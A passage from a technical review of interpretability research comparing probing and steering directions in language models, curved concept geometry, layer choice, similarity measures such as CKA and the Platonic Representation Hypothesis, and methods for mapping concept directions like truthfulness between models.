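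Probing worked best when λ was near τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. Held-out AUROC was then 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For steering truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. Probing and steering differed most in Gemma. There, the mean difference was barely better than chance as a truthfulness probe (AUROC 0.60), but adding it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one by about 75%.

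The assumption that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the output explains much of this pattern. Directions near the best probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along Δμ, so they should steer less than Δμ does. Predictions from this assumption correlated with the measured steering curves at 0.91 to 1.00, but they were too low for Gemma.

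Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the measurements at ten layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. The combinations share three models and two datasets, so they provide far fewer than 60 independent confirmations. The result is still fairly robust, because it also held at the main layer when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

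The exact position of the best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate λ beat the mean difference by 27–56%, but with matching texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker also computed their probes from the formula above, so the results may not hold exactly for the logistic regression probes common in practice.

Even within one model, "the direction of truthfulness" can mean two different vectors. Comparisons between models should match probes with probes and steering vectors with steering vectors, as Sadeghi and Becker did when they later transferred both kinds from one model to another.

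### When one direction is the wrong shape

Some language models arrange the weekdays in a circle. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* attributes the circle to the training text, in which "Monday" occurs with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days.

On a circle, no single vector means "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. A straight path between two days can also pass through points that aren't close to any day. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre.

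In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves affect what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day. They reduced the points to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days.

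To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn, along either the curve or the straight line between the two days' averages. Probability moved through the days in order on the curved path, but on the straight path it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. The table shows the outputs' total distance from the curve of normal outputs along each path, so lower is better.

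| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path did 2.8 times better on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

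This is good evidence that the curve has a causal role for these four concepts. However, both paths have the same endpoints, so the curve's advantage is only in the steps between them, which matters less to someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday. Layer 28 is also close to the output of a 32-layer model, so a resemblance between its activations and the output probabilities is less surprising than it would be in an earlier layer.

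Some concepts need more than one dimension. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with random walks on it. The activations for the squares formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions almost entirely vertically on the grid, and moving along the other shifted them almost entirely horizontally.

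### Regions and subspaces

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study regions and subspaces rather than single directions. If a concept is curved or has several dimensions, a method that looks for single directions will split it across many of them without showing which ones belong together.

Their alternative divides activation space into regions and approximates each activation as

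h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the ten columns of Wₖ span the main ways in which activations vary inside that region, and z says how far to move along each. We can rotate the columns of Wₖ and apply the opposite rotation to z without changing the approximation. A single column is therefore arbitrary, and the meaningful object is the subspace that all ten span.

Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, and did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Related regions often lay near each other. For example, regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. A language model judged that 61% of a sample of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

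Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the regions isolate variables that control a model's answers. For the continent of a place in Gemma, their method scored 85.7%, while sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a learned dictionary of directions, scored 71.7%. A supervised method that learns a subspace for the variable from labelled examples scored 84.2%. For a variable that points to the correct answer's position in a multiple-choice question, their method scored 80.2% and the supervised method 92.0%. When they used only the centres of the regions, the continent score stayed at about 86%, but the multiple-choice score fell to 39%. So the continent depends mostly on which region an activation is in, while the answer position depends on where it lies within the region.

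Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered better than adding a mean difference in most settings. That comparison is weaker evidence about geometry, because the two methods targeted different concepts and changed the activations in different ways. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

A single direction is still a reasonable first choice for a concept with two values, such as positive and negative sentiment. If a concept has an order, a cycle or several independent parts, researchers should look for a curve or a subspace in a second model.

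### Choosing the layer

A layer where a concept is easy to read may be a poor place to change it. The table gives Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness at five layers of Llama. They measured the effect of steering with the mean difference as the change in the answer margin.

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC of best probe | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
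| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

By layer 28, steering along the mean difference did almost nothing, even though the limit on side effects was looser there than at the earlier layers. Probing accuracy hardly fell, so someone who chose the layer by AUROC alone could pick one where steering fails. The pattern depends on the concept, since steering for sentiment in Llama was as strong at layer 28 as in the middle of the network.

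Henry (2026) argues in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that choosing a single best layer misses how a concept forms. For each layer, Henry divides the distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes. The concept stands out most at the layers where this ratio peaks, and the dips between peaks divide the network into spans of layers called zones. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model. Within one model, the directions at shallow and deep peaks had cosines of only 0.12 to 0.41. If this is typical, a concept has no single direction even within one model, and any comparison with a second model must specify the layer.

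The evidence for zones is thin. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the larger tests it cites come from Henry's own companion papers. Henry published seven predictions before the analysis, which confirmed none of them. The first version of the paper reported that concepts form in a similar order across architectures, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. The recomputed value for the second version was 0.05, and Henry withdrew the claim.

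The method also assigns every layer to some zone, so any concept will have at least one. Its causal test removes the direction between the class averages and then measures how far apart those averages are. Henry acknowledges that this partly guarantees a drop. In the one test on the models' predictions, removing the direction at peak layers had no more effect than removing it at matched control layers.

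Independent evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that a concept becomes readable gradually. Sadeghi and Becker compared ten layers and found that AUROC rose over roughly the first 40% of the network and then stayed high, forming one broad plateau rather than several peaks. However, they used a different measure and skipped many layers.

### How the search goes wrong

The two halves of a contrast set may differ in something other than the concept. If the honest texts are longer than the deceptive ones, for example, the mean difference will partly encode length. Held-out texts from the same source have the same flaw, so a high AUROC on them doesn't rule it out.

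One of Henry's contrast sets was supposed to capture whether a text has any moral valence, but its pairs mostly set moral texts against immoral ones. Human raters checked ten pairs and found none of them clean, although a probe can separate such opposites perfectly. Henry also generated all the original texts with one language model. When a follow-up used texts from 14 models, the depth at which a concept peaked shifted by a median of about 9% of the network's depth.

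Labels that come from a model's own behaviour can mislead in a similar way. Sadeghi and Becker looked for a direction for "unknown" by comparing questions that a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts with questions it never answered correctly. Depending on the model, 68–92% of the second group were questions it had declined to answer. The direction therefore mainly separated questions the model would decline from those it could answer. To help catch such problems, researchers can match texts for length and topic, ask people to check the pairs, and test on data from another source.

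A direction can also predict a concept without affecting the output, as at layer 28 in Llama. When steering does have an effect, a random direction with the same side effect is a useful control, because steering in almost any direction changes something. Among questions that Llama had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering towards "unknown" raised the share it declined by 44 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a random direction.

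Finally, a result may depend on the prompt format and the token position. Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from their truthfulness steering prompt and replaced the space between question and answer with a line break. In Gemma, the best probe's AUROC stayed at 0.968, but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Henry, found that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction but refusal at the last token of the template text that follows it. A researcher who looked only at the final token could miss harmfulness or mistake refusal for it.

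## Comparing two models by the relations among their concepts

Suppose model A represents dog as (1, 0), puppy as (0.8, 0.6) and car as (0, −1), while model B represents dog as (0, 1), puppy as (−0.6, 0.8) and car as (1, 0). The two dog vectors have a cosine of 0, so A's dog direction would not represent dog if copied into B. But within each model, the cosine is 0.8 between dog and puppy, 0 between dog and car, and −0.6 between puppy and car. These relations match because B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by 90°.

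Rotations preserve inner products. If a matrix R rotates the row vectors x and y, their inner product becomes (xR)(yR)ᵀ = xRRᵀyᵀ = xyᵀ, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. A researcher can therefore compare relations in two models without finding the rotation between their residual streams.

Stretching does change the relations. If we double the first coordinate in model A, the cosine between dog and puppy rises from 0.8 to 0.94, and that between puppy and car from −0.6 to −0.35. Puppy is still dog's nearest neighbour, though, so a comparison based only on nearest neighbours would give the same result.

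### Three methods

Each method starts by running the same n inputs through both models. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input. X and Y can have different widths, so the models can be of different sizes.

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) gives one score for the whole set of inputs. In its linear form, we subtract the average row from each matrix to get X_c and Y_c, and compute

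CKA(X, Y) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. We get the same number by writing down each model's inner products between all pairs of centred inputs and taking the cosine between the two tables. The score is 1 for the dogs and cars above. CKA ignores shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling, but not stretching or shearing. Directions with high variance dominate it because the formula squares the covariances.

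The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the average share of neighbours that an input has in common in the two models:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A. With k = 1, dog and puppy are each other's neighbours in both models and car's neighbour is dog, so the score is again 1. This score ignores exact distances and any distortion that leaves the neighbour sets intact. It also ignores how distant clusters lie relative to each other.

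*Relative representations* give each input a new vector instead of giving the pair of models a score. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced them in 2022, and Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, treats them as the foundation for a family of alignment methods. We choose m anchors a₁, …, a_m and replace each activation x with its cosines to them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_m)).

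With dog and car as anchors, puppy becomes (0.8, −0.6) in both models. The new vectors stay the same if the space is rotated or the length of x changes, but they lose information when there are few anchors. With dog as the only anchor, for example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both become 0.8. The new vectors are useful because a component trained on one model's cosines can also use another's. Huh and colleagues describe how Moschella and colleagues used this to connect an encoder trained in one language, such as English, to a decoder trained in another, such as French, without fitting a layer between them.

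### What two unrelated models would score

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's chance level grows with d/n, the width of the activations divided by the number of inputs. If both models' activations are independent Gaussian noise, the score is near d/(n + d). With vectors of 4,096 numbers and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.8 for two models that have nothing in common. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still raises the scores of wide models more.

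The inflation also occurs when the models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which the true CKA can have any value below 1, say 0.25, and prove that the measured score still approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

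Relative representations have a different problem with dimension. The cosine between two random vectors of 4,096 numbers is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so two unrelated models could give lists of cosines that differ little in absolute terms because nearly all the entries are small. More anchors wouldn't help. It is safer to check whether an input's list in A is closer to the same input's list in B than to other inputs' lists in B.

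The choice of layers also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

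Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth with a shuffled control. They pair the inputs wrongly at random many times, recompute the score each time, and find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. For a best-layer score, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model and take the maximum again, so the control includes the search. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum would still leave some inflation.

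### Are models converging?

These scores are best known as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks also had more similar neighbours. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned Wikipedia images, giving the language models the captions and the vision models the pictures. Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Language models that were more aligned with DINOv2, one of the vision models, also tended to do better on a test of common sense.

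CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, had the highest alignment with language models and lost some of it after fine-tuning on image classification. This result fits the hypothesis less well than the others because it suggests that alignment depends on the training objective as well as on capability.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the language–vision comparison with calibrated scores, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the distance that remains after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, but a version of CKA that concentrates on nearby points showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in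 how far apart those neighbours are.

Gröger and colleagues call this narrower finding, that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Calibration weakens the evidence for global convergence but doesn't rule it out, since the correlation is still 0.45. These correlations measure whether alignment rises with capability, not how much alignment there is.

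### How local is "local"?

A set of 1,024 images contains few close matches. A photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both models because the set has hardly any other vehicles. With millions of images, a vision model might place the photograph nearest to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model places its caption nearest to a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement holds in larger sets.

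Agreement on nearest neighbours mostly did not hold up in larger sets. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama-3B, the share of the 10 nearest neighbours in common fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the set. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues describe as local are broad categories rather than close matches.

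Pairs of models that process the same kind of input, either two language models or two vision models, did much better, still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. So set size alone doesn't explain the fall for images and text. However, one of the language pairs was OpenLlama-3B and OpenLlama-13B, which belong to the same family, so that pair provides little evidence about models from different developers.

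Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, to find out how much of the disagreement came from short captions. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. They also measured agreement with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Vision models from different families scored about 0.82 with each other. Image–text pairs scored only 51–58% as high as pairs of vision models on RSA, but 83–92% as high on CKA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and image and text models agreed best when the comparison kept only those three.

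The tendency for alignment to rise with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. When capability was measured by benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than simply using their average alignment for every model. The trend line still had some predictive value when capability was measured by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, or by text prediction. The vision models stayed the same, which may have limited how high alignment could go.

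The evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis now looks poor. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflicting results by placing the criteria for alignment in one ordering. Under the hypothesis, models agree by the criteria at the top, whereas neighbour overlap is near the bottom. Locating concepts is more promising than this suggests, because most people who want to move a probe have two language models, not a language model and a vision model. Even across modalities, a broad concept such as "vehicle" could have a counterpart when a fine distinction between two kinds of car doesn't.

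### Directions between concepts

A concept direction is usually a difference between two average activations, so we can also compare models by these differences, or *displacements*. Shang and colleagues did this for 25 vision models and 19 language models. They represented each concept by its average activation over examples. For each model, they reduced the activations to at most 500 dimensions and *whitened* them, which rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. They then fitted one rotation between each pair of models on 10,000 concepts and tested it on 10,000 others.

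The table shows the average cosines on the held-out concepts. The middle column compares the two models' vectors for one concept, such as dog, while the right column compares their displacements from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog.

| Model pair | Same concept | Displacement between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
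| One of each | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Displacements between individual images or captions matched less well than displacements between concepts, with a score of 0.73 for two language models. Averaging over examples probably removes details that differ between models. Displacements in randomly initialized networks had cosines near zero, so the agreement comes from training rather than the architecture. Models of different sizes also agreed. The score for individual captions was 0.61 between Llama3-8B and Bloomz-560M, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters.

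The figure of 0.91 is impressive, but the two models' original spaces may differ by more than a rotation. Whitening stretches each space in its own way, so the complete map from one model to the other can stretch and shear as well as rotate. Shang and colleagues also split the concepts at random, which makes the test easier because one breed of dog could be among the concepts used to fit the rotation and another among those used to test it.

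The table is good evidence that displacements agree, but the contrast between its two columns is weak evidence that displacements have a special structure that positions lack. After fitting the rotation, Shang and colleagues added each model's average activation back to its vectors. If those averages differ, the cosine between the two models' dog vectors falls. The cosine between their dog-minus-cat differences is unaffected, because the averages cancel in the subtraction. Without the averages, the two columns should be about equal, since the whitened vectors and their differences would contain the same proportions of shared and unshared variation.

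The same problem affects part of the paper's finding about fine-tuning. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP vision model for ten epochs, its agreement with the original on displacements fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the deep layers, while its agreement on positions changed by less than 0.05. A large average activation shared by both versions could hide real movement in the positions, but it doesn't affect the result for displacements.

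### How context moves a concept

The vector for a word also depends on the text around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied whether context moves concepts in the same way across 23 base models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. For about 1,000 words, they compared the activation in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w", with the activation in sentences that drew attention to one aspect of the word, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. The word's displacement is the difference between these two activations.

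A context moved different words in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variance. The differences between words were partly systematic. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones (rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less far (−0.22 to −0.32). If this is typical, a single steering vector for "the emotional side of things" can only be approximate, even within one model.

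To test whether the pattern is shared, Hu and colleagues used one model's relations to predict another model's displacements. They divided the words into 80% for training and 20% for testing. For a test word w, the predicted displacement in model B is

φ̂_B(w) = Σⱼ sⱼ φ_B(wⱼ) / Σⱼ |sⱼ|,

where the wⱼ are the training words, φ_B(wⱼ) is the displacement of wⱼ in B, and sⱼ is the cosine between the displacements of w and wⱼ in model A. If puppy moves much as dog does in A, for instance, the formula predicts that puppy will move much as dog does in B.

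Hu and colleagues used the relations from Qwen2.5-7B to predict how words would move in Llama3.1-8B, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B at three depths. They checked whether the predictions ranked words correctly by how far they moved, and whether the predicted directions were right after subtracting the average displacement. Both scores were clearly positive in every case, while predictions from shuffled relations or random vectors scored near zero. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a bar chart.

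The prediction is a vector in B's own coordinates, which neither CKA nor a nearest-neighbour score can provide. The method requires B's displacements for the training words, so it can't find a concept in a completely unexplored model, but the result shows that relations and a set of known positions can together give an approximate location. The experiment lacks a useful control that uses similarities from a simple word-frequency model. Those might have predicted B's displacements as well as Qwen's similarities did, in which case the result would show that related words move alike in B, but little about what A and B share.

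A separate experiment partly addresses this concern for the positions of words. At matching depths, CKA between most pairs of models was above 0.7, and language models agreed with each other more than with Word2Vec or GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement. Hu and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, so inflation from width is unlikely to explain these scores.

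Agreement on displacements also rose with capability. Across 16 models, CKA with the largest Qwen model correlated with performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at r = 0.78. Its correlation with model size was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Five of the 16 models were from the Qwen family, so shared training data may account for some of the trend.

### Matching models without paired inputs

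To use any of these methods, we need to know which activation in A corresponds to which in B. Sometimes we can work this out from the relations alone. If we removed the labels from the three vectors in the opening example, only one vector in each model would have cosines of 0.8 and 0 with the other two, so that vector must be the one for dog. This fails if the vectors are arranged too regularly. Three vectors at 120° to each other can be matched in six ways, and all six preserve the relations equally well.

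Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced a method of this kind, vec2vec, for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. The researcher collects vectors from two models for two different sets of texts. Small networks translate each model's vectors into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Training combines several aims:

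- Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from real ones. A further network learns to tell them apart, and the translator learns to make this harder.
- Translating a vector from A to B and back should return the original.
- Vectors that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

For the best pairs of models, translated vectors had a cosine of up to 0.92 with the true ones, and vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors perfectly. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, described the original training as compute-intensive and unstable, and replaced it with a simpler procedure that makes a tentative matching, fits a linear map to it, and refines both in turn. It matched or exceeded the original's results with a small fraction of the compute. So vec2vec's success doesn't depend on its elaborate training, and a linear map seems to be enough for these models.

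It is less clear how far this extends. Embedding models are trained to place passages with similar meanings close together, which directly shapes the relations vec2vec relies on. A chatbot is not trained to do this, and its residual stream contains a vector for every token at every layer. The two sets of texts also need to cover similar subjects, or the two clouds of vectors will have different shapes. The evidence is weaker still across modalities. Koepke and colleagues point out that one well-known attempt to match images and text without pairs used datasets with only 100 classes, and they argue that such results do not scale to realistic data.

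### What a high score leaves open

A high CKA between two models does not locate any concept in either of them. It is also an average, so it can stay high even when the two models represent one concept in unrelated ways. Suppose each model has two independent coordinates, one for the topic of a text and one for whether the text is deceptive. The topic coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and is identical in both models, while the deception coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated between them. CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99. For studying a particular concept, it is better to compare the models on inputs that differ in that concept and little else.

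A high score also doesn't establish what the shared structure represents. Most large language models train on overlapping web text, so the structure they share may reflect patterns specific to that text as well as facts about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, perhaps one based on the tasks a system performs.

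Finally, these scores come from recording activations without changing them, so a high score is not conclusive evidence about behaviour. Two models could have matching directions for truthfulness at a late layer where steering has almost no effect in either. Low scores are also inconclusive, since Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models continued to behave alike although their internal representations did not align.

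## Fitting a map between two models and carrying a concept across

Since similarity scores don't locate a concept, a researcher who wants to find the second model's truthfulness direction from the first model's needs a map that turns vectors in the first activation space into vectors in the second. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose anchors, such as ordinary sentences or common words. They need no labels for the concept.
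2. Choose a layer in each model.
3. Run the anchors through models A and B and record a pair of vectors (x, y) for each anchor.
4. Fit a matrix that carries each x close to its y.
5. Use the fit to move the concept direction from A to B.
6. Test the moved direction in B, on texts or words that played no part in the fit.

The test needs two comparisons. B's own direction, found with labelled examples, gives a rough idea of how well any direction could do. A shuffled control, which repeats the procedure with wrongly paired anchors, gives the score to expect by chance. For example, an AUROC of 0.85 for a moved truthfulness probe is excellent if B's own probe scores 0.87 and the shuffled one 0.50, but it means much less if the shuffled one scores 0.80.

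### Rotations and ridge maps

Put the centred activations in two matrices, X for model A and Y for model B, with one row per anchor. The matrix YᵀX then records how the coordinates of the two models vary together. Like any matrix, it amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation, which we can write as UΣVᵀ. The Procrustes map drops the stretch Σ and keeps the rest:

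R = UVᵀ.

A ridge map is the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term allows any stretch or shear that improves the fit, and the second penalizes large coefficients. Murphy and Brostow point out that W approaches YᵀX/λ as λ grows. The Procrustes map starts from the same matrix, so a heavily penalized ridge map can differ less from a rotation.

A Procrustes map between models of different widths can preserve lengths in only as many dimensions as the narrower model has. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, while the image-patch vectors in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures, have 1,024. A Procrustes map from Llama to Qwen therefore discards at least three quarters of Llama's dimensions.

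### How many anchors are enough

Suppose again that model A represents dog as (1, 0), puppy as (0.8, 0.6) and car as (0, −1), while model B represents them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). We fit a map on dog and car and hold out puppy to test it. With the correct pairs, the map is a 90° rotation, which carries puppy to (−0.6, 0.8), B's vector for puppy.

Now suppose we pair A's dog with B's car and A's car with B's dog. The matrix diag(1, −1) also fits these wrong pairs with zero error, but it carries puppy to (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of −0.96 with puppy's true vector in B.

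The same thing happens in wide models whenever there are no more anchors than dimensions. Let X and Y hold the activations before centring, and suppose that no anchor's vector in A is a combination of the others. XXᵀ is then invertible, and the matrix

W = Yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

satisfies WXᵀ = Yᵀ whatever Y contains. A perfect fit on the anchors is therefore no evidence that the models have anything in common. A ridge penalty prevents an exact fit, but the fit can still be close.

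Rotations are harder to fit to wrong pairs because they preserve angles. The wrong pairs above fitted a reflection, which Procrustes allows, only because dog and car are perpendicular in both models. But unrelated vectors in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular, so a few anchors constrain a rotation very little.

Even with more anchors than dimensions, an unpenalized linear map fits unrelated vectors partly by chance. It explains about d/n of their variance, where d is A's width and n is the number of anchors. For 4,096 dimensions and 12,800 anchors, this is 32%.

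An experiment in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. The paper proposes that an affine map (a linear map plus a fixed offset) relates models that share training data and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Part of its evidence comes from sparse autoencoders trained on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 16,384 directions. The researchers fitted a linear map from the larger model's dictionary to the smaller one's, pairing entries by index, although the order of entries in such a dictionary is normally arbitrary. The total error was about 114, which they considered small.

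The map's error is about what chance would give if all the directions have length one, as is usual for these dictionaries. The smaller model's dictionary then has a total norm of √16,384 = 128. The larger model has 3,584 dimensions, so a map between unrelated dictionaries would explain about 22% of the variance and leave an error of about 113. The paper's control used random matrices and gave much larger errors, but the size of those errors depends on the scale of the random entries. Shuffling the dictionary would have been a better control. The paper's steering experiments are more informative than the map's error.

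### Pairing the layers

Researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth, as Sadeghi and Becker did with layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. This is convenient, but two models may not reach the same stage of processing at the same relative depth.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the pairing from data instead. Their method, MATCHA, predicts all the layers of a target model from all the layers of a source model. For each target layer, it gives every source layer a weight that depends on the input, with the weights adding up to one. It then averages the source layers using those weights and passes the result through one matrix and a small network, both shared across layers. The researchers trained it on activations at the last token of prompts from LIMA, a collection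 of 1,030 training conversations.

The tests covered 42 ordered pairs of seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One baseline differed from MATCHA only in pairing layers by relative depth, which isolates the effect of the pairing. The table compares the two on a nearest-neighbour retrieval score, where 1 is perfect.

| Model pair | Relative depth | Learned pairing |
|---|---|---|
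| Similar size | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The gain was smaller on other scores, and at most 0.014 on one of them. Weighting the layers by CKA similarity gave retrieval scores of 0.54 to 0.63, which was worse than using relative depth. Although CKA is good for comparing layers, it is apparently not a good way to choose them for a map.

The learned weights mostly matched early layers with early layers and late with late, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Restricting the map to the single best source layer lowered every retrieval score. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and averaging them may simply reduce noise. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the work of one target layer is spread over several source layers.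 Matching layers by relative depth is still a reasonable default, especially for a researcher who wants one fixed matrix.

### Why steering vectors and probes move differently

Sudakov and colleagues leave the probe where it is and move the activations to it. For a linear map, this is equivalent to moving the probe, and it shows how a probe has to move. Suppose we have a truthfulness probe w for model A and want to use it on model B. We fit a reverse map from B to A, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, and apply the probe to the result:

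wᵀ(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc.

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map times the original probe.

A steering vector is a displacement, so it moves with the forward map, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. If we add δ to A's activation, the predicted activation in B changes by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ.

The offset b cancels, but Bello and colleagues' printed formula for moving a steering vector adds it. If their steering experiments followed that formula, each moved vector contained a fixed component unrelated to the concept.

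As an example of the two laws, let M = diag(2, ½), so that B doubles A's first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map is diag(½, 2). The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) as a probe, and the cosine between the two is only 0.47. In A, the probe (1, 1) gives a score of 4 to two texts with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). In B, their activations become (6, 0.5) and (2, 1.5), and the correct probe, (0.5, 2), still gives both a score of 4. Using the steering vector (2, 0.5) as the probe would give them 12.25 and 4.75.

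The two laws coincide for a rotation R. Its reverse map is Rᵀ, and transposing that gives R again.

A map between real models of different widths has no exact inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker fit M and N separately. They attribute the two laws to Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who trained the two maps together so that each would undo the other.

Using the wrong law can ruin a transfer. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. With the steering law, which is wrong for probes, the transferred probes had −10% to 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, compared with 86–91% with the probe law. Mean differences taken from Gemma need the steering law. They had 62–81% of the intended steering effect with that law, but −13% to 7% with the probe law.

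### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

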